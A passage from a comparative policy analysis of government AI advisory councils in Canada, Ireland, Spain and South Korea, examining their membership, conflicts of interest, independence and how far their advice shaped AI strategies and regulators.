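Civil society groups decided to boycott the process. On 6 November 2025 they sent ministers an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), which drew over 150 signatures. They demanded a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a new survey to replace the official one, which they considered biased towards business. They said they would not lend legitimacy to "an outcome already decided from behind closed doors". The government did not extend the public deadline, and some signatories organised their own "People's Consultation on AI", which ran until March 2026.

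The Advisory Council had advised the government on this two years earlier, in June 2023, when its members supported "deep citizen engagement on key policies" as one of three priorities for a letter to the minister. The 30-day sprint drew more than 11,000 submissions, and ISED called it the largest public consultation in its history. But it was close to the opposite of deep engagement, because the timetable favoured people with the time and money to respond quickly.

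The task force members also needed longer than planned, and ISED published their reports in early February 2026. It released the full reports and the raw survey data, which made this process considerably more open than the council's meetings. It also published a summary it had written partly with four language models. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, ran the reports through two other models and got different results. He argued that ISED had softened the members' advice to suggest a consensus that did not exist. Attard-Frost similarly found that the summary combined calls for strong regulation with calls for faster adoption, without indicating how common each was or how the government would choose between them.

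### What reached AI for All

The government launched the strategy, called AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its three objectives are trust in AI, opportunity for Canadians and national control over critical AI systems. Its main economic goals are to speed up adoption, foster national champions and build sovereign AI infrastructure. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026) reports that two members of the task force had made proposals in these areas.

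Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google who was then a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, said Canada should announce that it would become the world's cheapest provider of safe data centres. The strategy also favours data centres, but mainly because the government wants computing capacity under Canadian control, whereas Pichette wanted Canada to compete on price. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed "moonshot" projects that would lead to wider infrastructure being built. The government has since asked a new council to help generate "AI-focused missions", which resemble Agrawal's projects loosely at best.

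Pichette also urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion. In October 2026, 11 months after his submission, the government announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in the company. This decision broadly matched his specific advice, but the government had put "scaling our champions" in the title of his theme before he wrote the submission. Adoption and infrastructure were also among the eight themes, and Solomon had stressed digital sovereignty in the speech that announced the task force. The minister's instructions to the task force therefore already included the strategy's main economic goals, so its members did not set the direction, though they may have influenced the details.

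The strategy follows the advice less closely on safety. Many respondents to the public consultation wanted binding rules, and some asked for strict liability laws and penalties. ISED reported a "general consensus" for transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa objected that such tools amount to self-regulation without a legal framework to back them, and called the result "a rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading". Solomon had already said that he would avoid "over-indexing" on preventing harm. The strategy did make trust one of its three objectives. BetaKit, a technology news site, reported that the strategy contained $2.3 billion in spending but few details on new privacy rules.

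The government has been more willing to fund safety research than to regulate AI. BetaKit reported that Canada and Germany had backed LawZero, Bengio's organisation for developing safe AI, with $300 million. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, had served on the task force under the security theme. His role does not establish that his report secured the money, because Bengio had direct access to ministers long before the task force existed.

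### Thirteen members and an agenda from the top

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how AI for All should develop. ISED's two older groups continue alongside it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members. They include Bengio and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who both work mainly on AI safety and regulation. Sanja Fidler formerly led a research lab at Nvidia, and Valérie Pisano runs Mila.

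Most of the others come from business, finance or government. Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs co-founded investment firms, John Graham runs the national pension fund's investment arm and Louis Vachon used to head a bank. Michelle Zatlyn co-founded the internet company Cloudflare, and Eric Lamarre advises the consulting firm McKinsey. Jody Thomas is a former national security adviser. Thomas Pitfield, now a senator, was Carney's principal secretary. Pichette's seat comes with his job as head of Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is supposed to modernise public services and spread AI through them. Carney had appointed him to that job in September.

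A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and cabinet, supports the council. Carney will "play an active role in setting the council's agenda", according to The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026). Ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy decisions. South Korea has gone further by putting its President in charge of a council.

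There is no public indication of whether the council's members are paid or can publish advice without Carney's permission, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that they had produced a first report. Pichette told a parliamentary committee in November that his salary is $1 a year, but that is for running the agency. The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026) reports that he also said he would give a government stipend to charity.

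### Who is missing, and who stands to gain

Within weeks, the campaign AI by All objected to the membership in an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. It accepted that the members had useful expertise but found no designated representative of civil society, Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people. It asked for seats for these groups and a separate arrangement with Indigenous governments. It also argued that the council needed people who understood mental health, inequality and the environment. The task force had a similar gap, so the government had heard the criticism a year before it chose the council's members.

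Conflicts of interest are the other objection, and Pichette's is the best documented. He joined Cohere's board in 2025 and left in September 2026. Inovia co-led a funding round for Cohere in September 2025, two months before he advised the government to make the company a national champion. The government's $1.6 billion is part of a later round, planned at $7 billion, in which Inovia was also a named investor. Conservative members of Parliament questioned him about this on 19 November (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*).

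Pichette said he had cut all ties with Cohere and resigned from Inovia. He also said he was moving his remaining Inovia investments into a blind trust controlled by an independent manager. He had known over the summer that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment, but said he had no part in Inovia's decision to join the latest funding round. His chief operating officer will handle the agency's decisions about Cohere. This arrangement does not settle what he should do on the council, whose agenda includes national champions. General advice to support them could help Cohere without naming it.

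Other members have interests too. Agrawal's and Jacobs's firms run AI funds, and Fidler has founded an AI company. BetaKit reported that Mila was negotiating for new federal money before Carney appointed its chief executive to the council. Bengio's LawZero already had Canadian support. A strict abstention rule would leave few members to discuss government funding for AI, as it would on the US President's science council.

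The case for putting such a council close to the Prime Minister is that AI policy involves several departments. The industry department promotes AI companies, the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees how the public service uses AI, and other ministries handle defence, privacy and labour. ISED's council could persuade its own minister and still fail because another department disagreed. Carney can settle such disputes, and his office said the council would pay particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. Access to him also removes several steps at which the older council's advice could stall.

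But the same arrangement lets Carney decide what his advisers discuss. They would struggle to press him on a subject he leaves off the agenda unless they have the right to advise on their own initiative, and without a right to publish, they would find it hard to tell the public that he had rejected their advice. Pitfield's appointment adds to the doubt about independence because he recently worked for Carney. Bengio and Hadfield can more easily disagree in public because both had international reputations before Carney appointed them.

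## Ireland: a volunteer council with its own workplan

Ireland's AI Advisory Council is much like Canada's oldest one. Its members are unpaid, and the enterprise department supplies its secretariat. But the Irish members could choose their own subjects, and the government published their papers under the council's name. In February 2025 they made several proposals specific enough to compare with what the government did next.

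The council first met on 17 January 2024. Dara Calleary, then the junior minister for digital policy, had appointed 14 members for an initial two years. Patricia Scanlon, founder of the speech-recognition company SoapBox Labs, volunteered to chair it. Its advice would go to the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, and to individual ministers on request, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*. On paper, this gave the members a direct route to a group of senior ministers, whereas Canada's council works through a single department. Calleary described the council as an "agile sounding board", which suggests he mainly wanted people to try ideas out on.

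The Department of Enterprise sought extra members for the council in September 2024. Its *Call for Expressions of Interest* gives the expected workload as five to 15 days a year. The department may refund travel costs but pays no fee. The council had 15 members after changes that November, so together they could offer 75 to 225 days a year, at most about what one full-time official works.

Seven of the 15 members came from business, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. They included Emma Redmond, a lawyer at OpenAI, and Sasha Rubel, who works on public policy for Amazon Web Services. Six were university researchers. The other two were a technology lawyer and a former trade union official. As in other countries, some members had a commercial interest in the advice. Two ran AI start-ups, and the council recommended better incentives for investing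 in such companies.

The members' job was to answer government requests, carry out their own workplan, and explain AI to the public. Explaining AI took up some of their limited time. By February 2025, members had taken part in hundreds of events and interviews.

As a condition of the workplan, members were supposed to avoid duplicating policies that the government was already carrying out, including the national AI strategy. If they had followed this strictly, their influence would be easier to measure, because fewer of their proposals would have matched existing work. But the condition did not cover measures that officials were still planning or that EU law would soon require.

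### Who decides what the council publishes

The government publishes the council's four papers, all from early 2025, on its website. They are a main report and longer papers on education, the creative industries and police use of facial recognition. The members presented their advice to Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, and Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, and sent it to the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister. The Government of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* lists minutes of eight meetings up to September 2025. Five of the meetings were in 2024, more than the required minimum of three.

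The official list of functions does not specify whether the council could publish without the department's consent, and the members depended on the department for staff. They had more freedom to speak than to publish, since public communication was part of their job, and Scanlon used that freedom to repeat the council's main request in parliament. A minister could probably have delayed a paper, but would have found it harder to keep the advice secret.

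### The AI Office and EU law

In its main report, the AI Advisory Council called for a "dedicated Irish AI Office", a central authority that would coordinate strategy and policy across all departments and set clear measures of success. Ireland now has an AI Office. The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported its first appointments in August 2026, 18 months after the council's advice.

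EU law is a more likely cause of the office than the council's advice, although the office looks like the council's greatest success. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires each member state to name authorities to enforce it and a single point of contact, so Ireland had to organise AI supervision whatever the council recommended. The Government of Ireland's *NESC Report* describes the office as "the central coordinating authority for the EU AI Act". The council had wanted an office in charge of AI policy as a whole.

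The act did not require Ireland to create a new office, and the government could have given the coordinating role to an existing regulator. The council may have helped persuade ministers to set up a separate body. One of its members, the law professor Deirdre Ahern, made the case again in June 2025, telling a parliamentary committee that a well-resourced office mattered for Ireland's competitiveness (Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI*). By that August the government was planning the office. The timing is consistent with the council having changed the decision, but no published draft or testimony from an official shows that it did.

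The part of the proposal that EU law did not require is a better test of influence, and the government took much longer to act on it. In October 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, brought his cabinet a plan for a committee of ministers on the regulation and impact of AI, which he would chair (The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026)). The committee could coordinate departments at least as well as the office the council proposed, because ministers can settle disputes that officials cannot. But Martin announced it 20 months after the council's report, during an AI summit that Ireland was hosting as part of its EU presidency. The summit gave him a reason, apart from the council's advice, to show that the government was organised.

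### An observatory for business instead of jobs

The council's most distinctive proposal was an "AI Observatory", a public source of up-to-date figures on how AI was affecting the country, including jobs, skills, investment and public attitudes. The members argued that nobody yet knew how AI would affect demand for workers or the distribution of income. Early signs of change might be hard to see in ordinary statistics because few Irish companies had adopted AI and unemployment was low.

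Scanlon argued for an observatory in her opening statement to the parliamentary committee in June 2025. Without one, she wrote, Ireland would be "navigating tomorrow's changes with yesterday's map". The Journal's *Calls for Government to set up watchdog to monitor job losses* quotes her as writing of possible job losses, "We cannot predict the pace or scale".

In February 2026 the government published a new digital and AI strategy with 90 planned actions. One was an Observatory for Business AI Readiness, which will develop "intelligence on enterprise use of AI in Ireland", according to the Government of Ireland's *Government publishes new digital AI strategy*. The council had used the word "observatory" for a body with a different purpose. The government's observatory can show how many companies use AI and where adoption is slow, but not necessarily whether people are losing their jobs, which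 the council most wanted to know.

Of the four proposals, the observatory seems the most likely to have started with the council. EU law did not require one, and the council had asked for one a year before the strategy. But the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, also reported on AI. In its account of that report, the government said that many of the strategy's actions, including the business observatory and the AI Office, addressed NESC's priorities. Both bodies can therefore claim influence over the same decisions, and the government chose to link those decisions to NESC. One can say only that the AI council probably helped to put an observatory on the agenda and that the government then decided what it would cover.

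In October 2026, The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reported that Martin had announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace and urged critics to focus on the positives. The forum deals with the council's subject, but discussion cannot replace the data needed to test predictions such as Martin's about public service jobs. The council had wanted an observatory to check such predictions.

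The council could have done more to support its own proposal. In February 2025 the members said they were preparing fuller advice on skills and work, but in March 2026 the Government of Ireland's *AI Advisory Council Advice Papers* still listed only the original four papers. A secretariat with researchers could have costed an observatory and designed its first survey, but that would have been a lot to ask of volunteers with a few days a year.

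### Guidance for schools

On education, the council asked the government to publish guidelines on generative AI for primary and secondary schools, further education and universities. It wanted them to be consistent with one another and easy to update. It also called for teacher training and AI tools that would be private, secure and free for every teacher and student. The members said Irish-language schools needed particular attention because AI tools might not support Irish well.

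In August 2025, Malcolm Byrne, who chaired the parliamentary committee, observed that students were already using AI and needed an ethical framework for it (The Irish Times' *Ireland could be ‘AI Island’ but must act promptly* (2025)). The education department published guidance for schools that autumn. The guidance matches part of the council's advice, but the department would probably have needed to issue something anyway, since teachers had to decide what to do about homework written by chatbots. EU law is unlikely to have prompted the guidance because it leaves the content of teaching to national governments.

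The council may have brought the guidance forward or improved it. Showing this would require evidence that the government acted on the council's more unusual requests, such as a common approach from primary school to university or free access to tools. Guidance for schools alone meets neither request.

### Safeguards on police facial recognition

Facial recognition is the clearest case of the council joining a debate that the government had already started. In December 2023, a month before the council first met, the justice department published a draft law to let the police use the technology. So the members wrote about what should happen "if a decision is made to legislate", without recommending for or against doing so.

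The council's conditions were fairly strict. An act of parliament, not a minister's regulations, should state what the police could use facial recognition for and how they could compile databases of faces. Before the police bought a system, independent experts should test it under Irish policing conditions and on all demographic groups. There should be special rules for purchasing, and regular independent audits once the system was in use. The Irish police did not use facial recognition when the council reported (Morris, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council provides recommendations to Irish Government*), so all these safeguards could still make a difference.

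A clear legal basis for police facial recognition would be weak evidence of the council's influence, because the government had already planned legislation. EU law also covers some of the same issues. The AI Act treats police facial recognition as high-risk, although an opt-out in the EU treaties exempts Ireland from the strictest limits on police use. Requiring independent tests before purchase would be stronger evidence, because they would cost money and delay the project, so the government would be less likely to adopt them without outside pressure. The government did not commit to the tests in its first reaction to the report.

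### A promise to consider the advice

That reaction was polite and vague. Burke promised to ensure that the members' "views and expert advice is considered by Government", according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland's AI Advisory Council Report to Government* (2025). Smyth said the advice would receive "full consideration". She had met the members shortly before and thanked them in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, for their "completely voluntary" work (Oireachtas, 2025).

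Neither minister accepted or rejected any proposal, or set a date for doing so. There has been no public sign of a formal response since then, and the government's page of advice papers lists none. The closest thing to a response is the strategy of February 2026, which came a year later and covered some of the same subjects, but it sets out 90 actions rather than replying to a particular report. The council wanted an observatory for jobs, but the government announced one for business. A duty to respond would have required ministers to explain the change.

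### What parliament took from the council

The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has members from both houses of parliament and began work in 2025, was more receptive to the council. The committee heard from Scanlon and Ahern in June. Two months later, Byrne said he would be "disappointed" if the AI Office and the observatory were not running in 2026. The observatory he described would gather data on jobs and skills, as the council had wanted.

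In its first interim report, published in December 2025, the committee called for a coordinated, government-wide approach led by the AI Office, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. This is closer to the council's idea of the office than to the government's. eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation* adds that the committee wanted the office to have the necessary resources and technical experts, and saw the EU's AI Act as a "minimum baseline" for regulation. Ahern had asked in June for a well-resourced office.

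On other points the committee followed different witnesses. It wanted the AI Office to be independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest, because the state would both use and regulate AI. The advisory council had not asked for this in its main report, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, told the committee in October 2025 that the office, then part of the enterprise department, should be an independent body with its own budget and commissioner (Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025)).

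In a second interim report on 9 June 2026, the committee made 39 recommendations and again argued that the office should be outside any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). Two months later the government gave the office a board and a chairwoman. A board can make an office somewhat more independent of its parent department, but the government chose this board's members.

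### After the first two years

The council's initial term ended in January 2026, and there is no public sign that the government renewed the council, appointed new members or closed it. In March the department's website still listed the 15 people from November 2024 and described their term as an "initial period of two years". A government policy page still had a section on the council in May. A council with a fixed term and no basis in statute can stop working without anyone announcing a decision, though Britain did publish a notice when it closed its AI Council.

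Meanwhile, the government created other sources of advice. The new strategy included an AI Advisory Unit for the public service. In February 2026 the science minister, James Lawless, appointed the first 12 members of a National Science Advice Forum, which is meant to bring more scientific evidence into policy in general. They included Ahern and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist who also sat on the AI council, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Minister Lawless appoints first members of new National Science Advice Forum* (2026). Two of the AI council's experts therefore kept a formal route to ministers, whether or not the council still meets.

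## Spain: one advisory body after another

Since 2017 the Spanish government has set up four expert groups to advise it on AI. None of them could make policy, but one had a legal role in choosing a board member for the country's AI regulator.

| Date | Body | How the government set it up | Size | Required output or meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Expert group on AI and big data | Presented by a secretary of state | 9 members | A white paper within six months |
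| July 2020 | AI Advisory Council | Ministerial order ETD/670/2020 | 10 to 20 members, with the minister as chair | Two full meetings a year |
| June 2024 | International Advisory Council on AI | Ministerial order TDF/619/2024 | 5 to 12 members, with an outside chair | One full meeting a year |
| April 2026 | Advisory committee of the AI regulator's ideas laboratory | Members appointed by resolution | 27 members | One full meeting a year |

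### From a white paper to a standing council

The government called the 2017 group its "wise people". According to ESMARTCITY, a Spanish technology news site, the nine members included employees of the bank BBVA and the telephone company Telefónica, several academics and a United Nations data specialist. Before parliament voted it out in June 2018, the government planned to use the group's white paper to write an ethical code on data for public bodies and a code of good practice for companies.

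The next government created the AI Advisory Council through a ministerial order, *Orden ETD/670/2020, de 8 de julio* (BOE, 2020). The order did not mention the 2017 group or its white paper. It made the economy minister, Nadia Calviño, the council's chair and her secretary of state for digitalisation the vice-chair. This put the council close to the minister, but it could meet only when she called a meeting.

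Members served for two years without pay. An official from the ministry's AI unit was the secretary and had to take minutes, but nobody had to publish them or the council's reports. The requirement to meet at least twice a year does not show how often the members met or what they advised.

### The rules of the international council

José Luis Escrivá, by then the minister for digital transformation, signed the order creating the International Advisory Council on 18 June 2024. *Orden TDF/619/2024, de 18 de junio* (BOE, 2024) gives the council four functions. Members advise the ministry on how to spread "inclusive" AI, how to assess AI's effects on industry, government and society, and the ideas that the new AI regulator will develop. They also propose changes for future versions of the national AI strategy.

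Two of these functions come almost word for word from Calviño's order, but Escrivá changed several of the rules. He gave the chair to an outside expert, which made the council less dependent on the minister. He also halved the required number of meetings and cut the members' terms from two years to one. Calviño had promised members "total autonomy" in their work, but Escrivá left that phrase out.

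The minister appoints the members, who receive only travel and living expenses, and can renew their terms. The ministry must supply the staff and equipment the council needs, but the order forbids any increase in staff costs, so the council could not hire its own researchers. Its secretary is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who is too senior to spend much time drafting. Members may not have a contract with the ministry when they join, but they may work for companies that the ministry helps to regulate. Niklas Lundblad of Google and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research both joined.

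The order provides for reports and states that they do not bind the government. It has no rule allowing the council to publish them or requiring the ministry to do so. The government also has no duty to respond.

### Two meetings in eleven months

The council first met in Madrid on 20 and 21 June 2024, and the order appeared in the gazette on the second day. The sociologist Manuel Castells chaired the council, and its ten other members included Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, and the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz. Few volunteer councils meet the head of government in their first week, but this one met the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024).

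The second meeting began on 12 May 2025 and covered technological sovereignty, algorithmic transparency, European regulation and competitiveness. By then Óscar López had replaced Escrivá as minister. *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), the announcement of the meeting, reports that López told the members about the government's progress, including a public family of language models and a €3 million contribution to a United Nations office in Valencia that would study AI governance. It does not mention any recommendations from the first meeting or what the government had done about them.

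The ministry's two announcements also differ on what the first meeting covered. The 2025 announcement lists the protection of children among the main topics, but the much longer list from 2024 does not include it. Published minutes would show whether members discussed it.

One member, Erika Staël von Holstein, runs the think tank Re-Imagine Europa, which published its own account of the meeting. *The International Advisory Council on AI convenes in Madrid* reports that the council stressed the importance of technological sovereignty, but gives no specific recommendation. It also says the council "outlined" the proposal for the office in Valencia, whereas the ministry had said that the minister told the members about it. Someone who read only the think tank's account might credit the council with a plan the government already had.

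### Strategies that came before the advice

Both of Spain's national AI strategies were written, or nearly so, when the government created a council to advise on them. In her July 2020 order, Calviño described the first strategy as "very advanced". One of that strategy's main measures was to create the AI Advisory Council. Members could have suggested changes in the five months before the government published the strategy that December, but they had no part in setting its direction.

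The cabinet approved the second strategy on 14 May 2024, five weeks before the international council first met. The older council had a better opportunity to influence the strategy because one of its three functions was to propose improvements for new versions. It is unclear whether its members used that opportunity. In June 2024 the ministry described the new strategy without mentioning the older council.

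The international council can still affect a third version if a minister keeps it going until officials start drafting, but its members' terms last only one year.

### The regulator and the choice of Nuria Oliver

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) inspects AI systems and can impose penalties. The government approved its statute in August 2023 and later called it the first agency of its kind in Europe. The preamble to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) traces the agency to the 2022 budget law, a law on start-ups, Spain's plan for spending EU recovery money, and the EU's draft AI Act. It cites no advice from the AI Advisory Council.

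As in Ireland, EU law explains most of this decision but did not require a new agency. Ministers chose to set one up a year before the act came into force, to be ready early. The council may have encouraged that choice, but it is not credited in the legal history, and the budget law had already provided for the agency in December 2021.

The council's role in appointing one member of the agency's board is much better documented. By statute, the board has nine members: the agency's president, its director, six officials from three ministries, and one outside expert. The AI Advisory Council had to propose the expert jointly with a second advisory body, the Permanent Commission for the Digitalisation of the Economy, Administration and Citizens, and the minister then made the appointment. The government had created the commission within a broader council on digital policy, according to BOE's *Resolución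 de 22 de noviembre de 2020* (2020).

In late 2023 the two bodies nominated Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist who runs a research foundation in Alicante and had belonged to the 2017 group, as ESMARTCITY reported. The minister appointed her, so the decision matched the advice. A nomination is easier to check than most advice, because the government either appoints the person or does not. This one also had legal weight, because the minister could not fill the seat without a nomination.

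It is uncertain whether the council changed the outcome. The minister who had the power to accept the proposal also chaired the council that helped make it. The secretary of state, Carme Artigas, was the council's vice-chair by virtue of her office and also president of the agency. Officials could therefore have suggested or discouraged names. The appointment would count as attributable uptake if there were evidence that the members had preferred Oliver to the ministry's candidate, but no such evidence is public.

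The seat gives its holder a vote on matters that advisers can usually only discuss. The board prepares the agency's draft budget, sets the criteria for hiring staff, and appoints or removes the director on the president's proposal. It dismissed the director, Ignacio Belda, on 18 December 2025, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). But the officials on the board can easily outvote one expert, and board members must keep its business confidential, which limits the expert's freedom to criticise the agency in public.

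### Three resignations over ADIA Lab

In March 2023 the economy ministry signed an agreement with ADIA Lab, a research centre backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, to put the lab's European headquarters in Granada. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that the centre would work on high-performance computing and AI. Three members of the AI Advisory Council resigned in protest that month.

The fullest account of the dispute is *Abu Dhabi petrodollars land in European AI but opacity sparks criticism*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. The group interviewed one of the three members who left, Carles Sierra, who directed a public AI research institute and was president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. He refused to accept a joint research venture with a fund controlled by a government "known for its lack of respect for human rights". He also objected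 that the council's members had learned of the agreement from the media. The journalist González Pascual also reported that three members had left over the agreement.

Sierra's second complaint is particularly damaging for the council because its chair headed the ministry that signed the agreement. Being close to a decision-maker helps a council only if that person raises decisions with it before making them, and the minister did not consult the members on this one, though it fell within their subject.

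Artigas, answering for the government, said in an interview that "diplomatic relations are one thing, activism is another, and science is another." She added that Spanish scientists in the programme would be free to follow ethical principles in their research. The government also argued that the research would fit the ethical and sustainable approach to AI that it supported in Europe. These replies addressed the content of the research but not Sierra's objection to the partner, and they did not explain why the ministry had not informed its advisers.

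The government kept the agreement. In April 2024 officials reported progress on the headquarters and stressed that the Abu Dhabi fund was paying for everything (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *The European headquarters of ADIA Lab in Granada advances in its commitments*, 2024). ADIA Lab and the University of Granada scheduled their third joint summer school for May 2026, according to DaSCI, the Andalusian data science institute that co-organises it.

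Resignation is one of the few ways unpaid advisers with no right to publish can put pressure on a government. It attracts press coverage and shows the public that the experts no longer support the policy. The three Spanish researchers resigned at a bad time, because the ministry had already signed a public agreement with a foreign partner and would have had to break it to give in. If they had known earlier, they could have threatened to resign while the ministry could still easily change or drop the plan.

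By leaving, they also gave up their say in the nomination for the agency's board later that year, and the council continued without its three most determined critics of the agreement.

### An ideas laboratory inside the regulator

In April 2026 López presented AESIA's new "ideas laboratory" in A Coruña, where the agency is based. CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, reported that its scientific director, Senén Barro, would chair the laboratory's advisory committee. The laboratory's subjects include disinformation, children's safety online, algorithmic bias against women and changes in the labour market.

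The committee is broader than the earlier bodies. *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, a list from the prime minister's office (La Moncloa), has nine academics, six people from public and international organisations, five from business associations and seven from unions, consumer groups, think tanks and other civil society organisations. Most of the non-academics represent their organisations. Campaigners in Canada asked for seats of this kind on their National Council but did not get them.

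The committee has less room to act than this membership suggests. It advises on the laboratory's plans and proposes experts for working groups, in coordination with the agency's management. Members can write short analysis notes on any subject they choose, but the laboratory's management must approve each note, according to La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio*. The seven managers are all officials, led by the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, who is also president of the agency. A note criticising the ministry's AI policy would therefore need approval from one of the people responsible for that policy.

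### New members and lost advice

Spain had reasonable grounds for bringing in new people. The 2017 group dealt mainly with data, and by 2024 Spain had to prepare for a European AI law and for models that barely existed when the group met. There were also two different jobs to do, and one council might have done both badly. A council of foreign experts can compare Spain with other countries, while the laboratory's committee can bring in Spanish unions and consumer groups.

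Some people also served on more than one body. Asunción Gómez, a computer scientist in the 2017 group, is on the 2026 committee. DaSCI (2020) announced that its then director, Francisco Herrera, would join the AI Advisory Council, and his official La Moncloa biography lists him as a vice-president of the new committee. None of the 11 members of the international council is on the new committee, although advising on the agency's thinking was one of their four functions.

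The advice, however, did not carry over from one body to the next. Escrivá's 2024 order neither mentioned the AI Advisory Council nor repealed the order that created it, whereas British ministers published a notice when they closed theirs. He did not ask the new members to review the old members' recommendations, and no minister had to report on those still unanswered. A council that meets once a year needs a second meeting to learn what happened to the advice it gave at the first. In Spain, a different minister was in office by the second meeting, and he opened it by listing his own achievements.

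## South Korea and Australia: a council led by the President and one never set up

A minister chaired Spain's first standing AI council, but the council had no power to decide anything. South Korea's President chairs a committee that both discusses and approves AI policy. Australia planned a permanent council of outside experts and spent 15 months looking for members, then abandoned the plan without appointing any.

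### Ministers and experts on one committee

President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the first version of the Korean committee on 26 September 2024, and the presidential office called it the central body for national AI policy. It had about 45 members, and the President appointed those from outside government for two years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Steering AI Policy Direction*. The newspaper reported at the launch that thirty members were private-sector experts and ten were of ministerial rank.

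That December the National Assembly gave the committee a basis in statute. The law, usually called the AI Basic Act and summarised in the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took effect in January 2026. By then the cabinet of a new president, Lee Jae-myung, had reorganised the committee and renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee. Rules the cabinet approved on 2 September 2025 make it the highest body that can "review, coordinate and decide" AI policy, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). None of the other councils described so far has the power to decide policy.

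Lee chairs the committee. It must have at least one full-time vice-chair, and 13 ministers and ministerial officials sit on it alongside the outside experts. Parameter's *South Korea unveils $72B AI strategy with new national committee* reported 34 private-sector members, including company executives. If that is right, outsiders outnumber officials by more than two to one. However, the ministers control the staff and budgets that any decision needs.

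Most of the work happens below the full committee. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported in 2026 that the committee had ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force. The subcommittees had met about 300 times, but the full committee only twice. A steering committee meets every two weeks. More than 150 private members attended the first-anniversary event in September 2026, so most of the outside experts must serve only at the lower levels. They can probably influence the details of a plan, but they seldom get to argue with the President.

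### Following the committee's decisions

At its launch on 8 September 2025, the committee approved plans to finish a national AI action plan by November and the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act by early October. It also agreed to reopen bidding for a private partner to build a national AI computing centre (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*).

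The action plan is the clearer of the two. The committee spent 100 days on a draft and briefed 330 institutions and organisations. It reported to the cabinet on 10 February 2026, about three months later than planned, then added detail and approved the final version at its second full meeting. The plan covers 2026 to 2028 and is statutory under the AI Basic Act, according to Digital Today's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. On 14 May the steering committee reviewed how much of the plan the government had carried out in the first quarter. Few of the councils in other countries could check so soon whether their recommendations were being carried out, or question the ministers responsible.

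The second strand is research spending. Digital Today's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair* reported that, at the same meeting in May, the steering committee discussed the results of its help in planning new research projects for 2027. The timing was good, because the new budget year was still more than seven months away. The committee also lists among its achievements a single public account of the government's AI budgets, which makes it easier to see what each ministry spends. Neither fact shows that an outside member's proposal changed any spending.

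Comparing the committee's advice with later decisions reveals little in South Korea. The President approves a plan as chair of the committee and then carries it out as head of government, so the advice and the decisions are almost certain to match. A better test is whether the outside experts changed the proposals that ministries brought to them. Checking this would require the subcommittees' drafts and minutes, with a record of who asked for each change.

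### Can the President's committee disagree with him?

There is no public record of the committee rejecting a policy the President wanted, which is unsurprising because he would have to preside over the rejection. The design also removes one of the best signs of independence, a list of recommendations that the government refused. If ministers talk the experts out of a proposal in a subcommittee, it never becomes formal advice, and outsiders don't learn that the ministers refused it.

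The closest thing to dissent came from Ha Jung-woo, who became the full-time vice-chair in August 2026. He said the government should review its national foundation model project, which supports Korean-made AI models, to see whether it still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he also wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI. He pointed out that the United States had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that June and could do so again. Ha was questioning the government's method, not its aim, and he was speaking for himself. Still, he could publicly ask whether a flagship project works, which is more freedom than the council's design might suggest.

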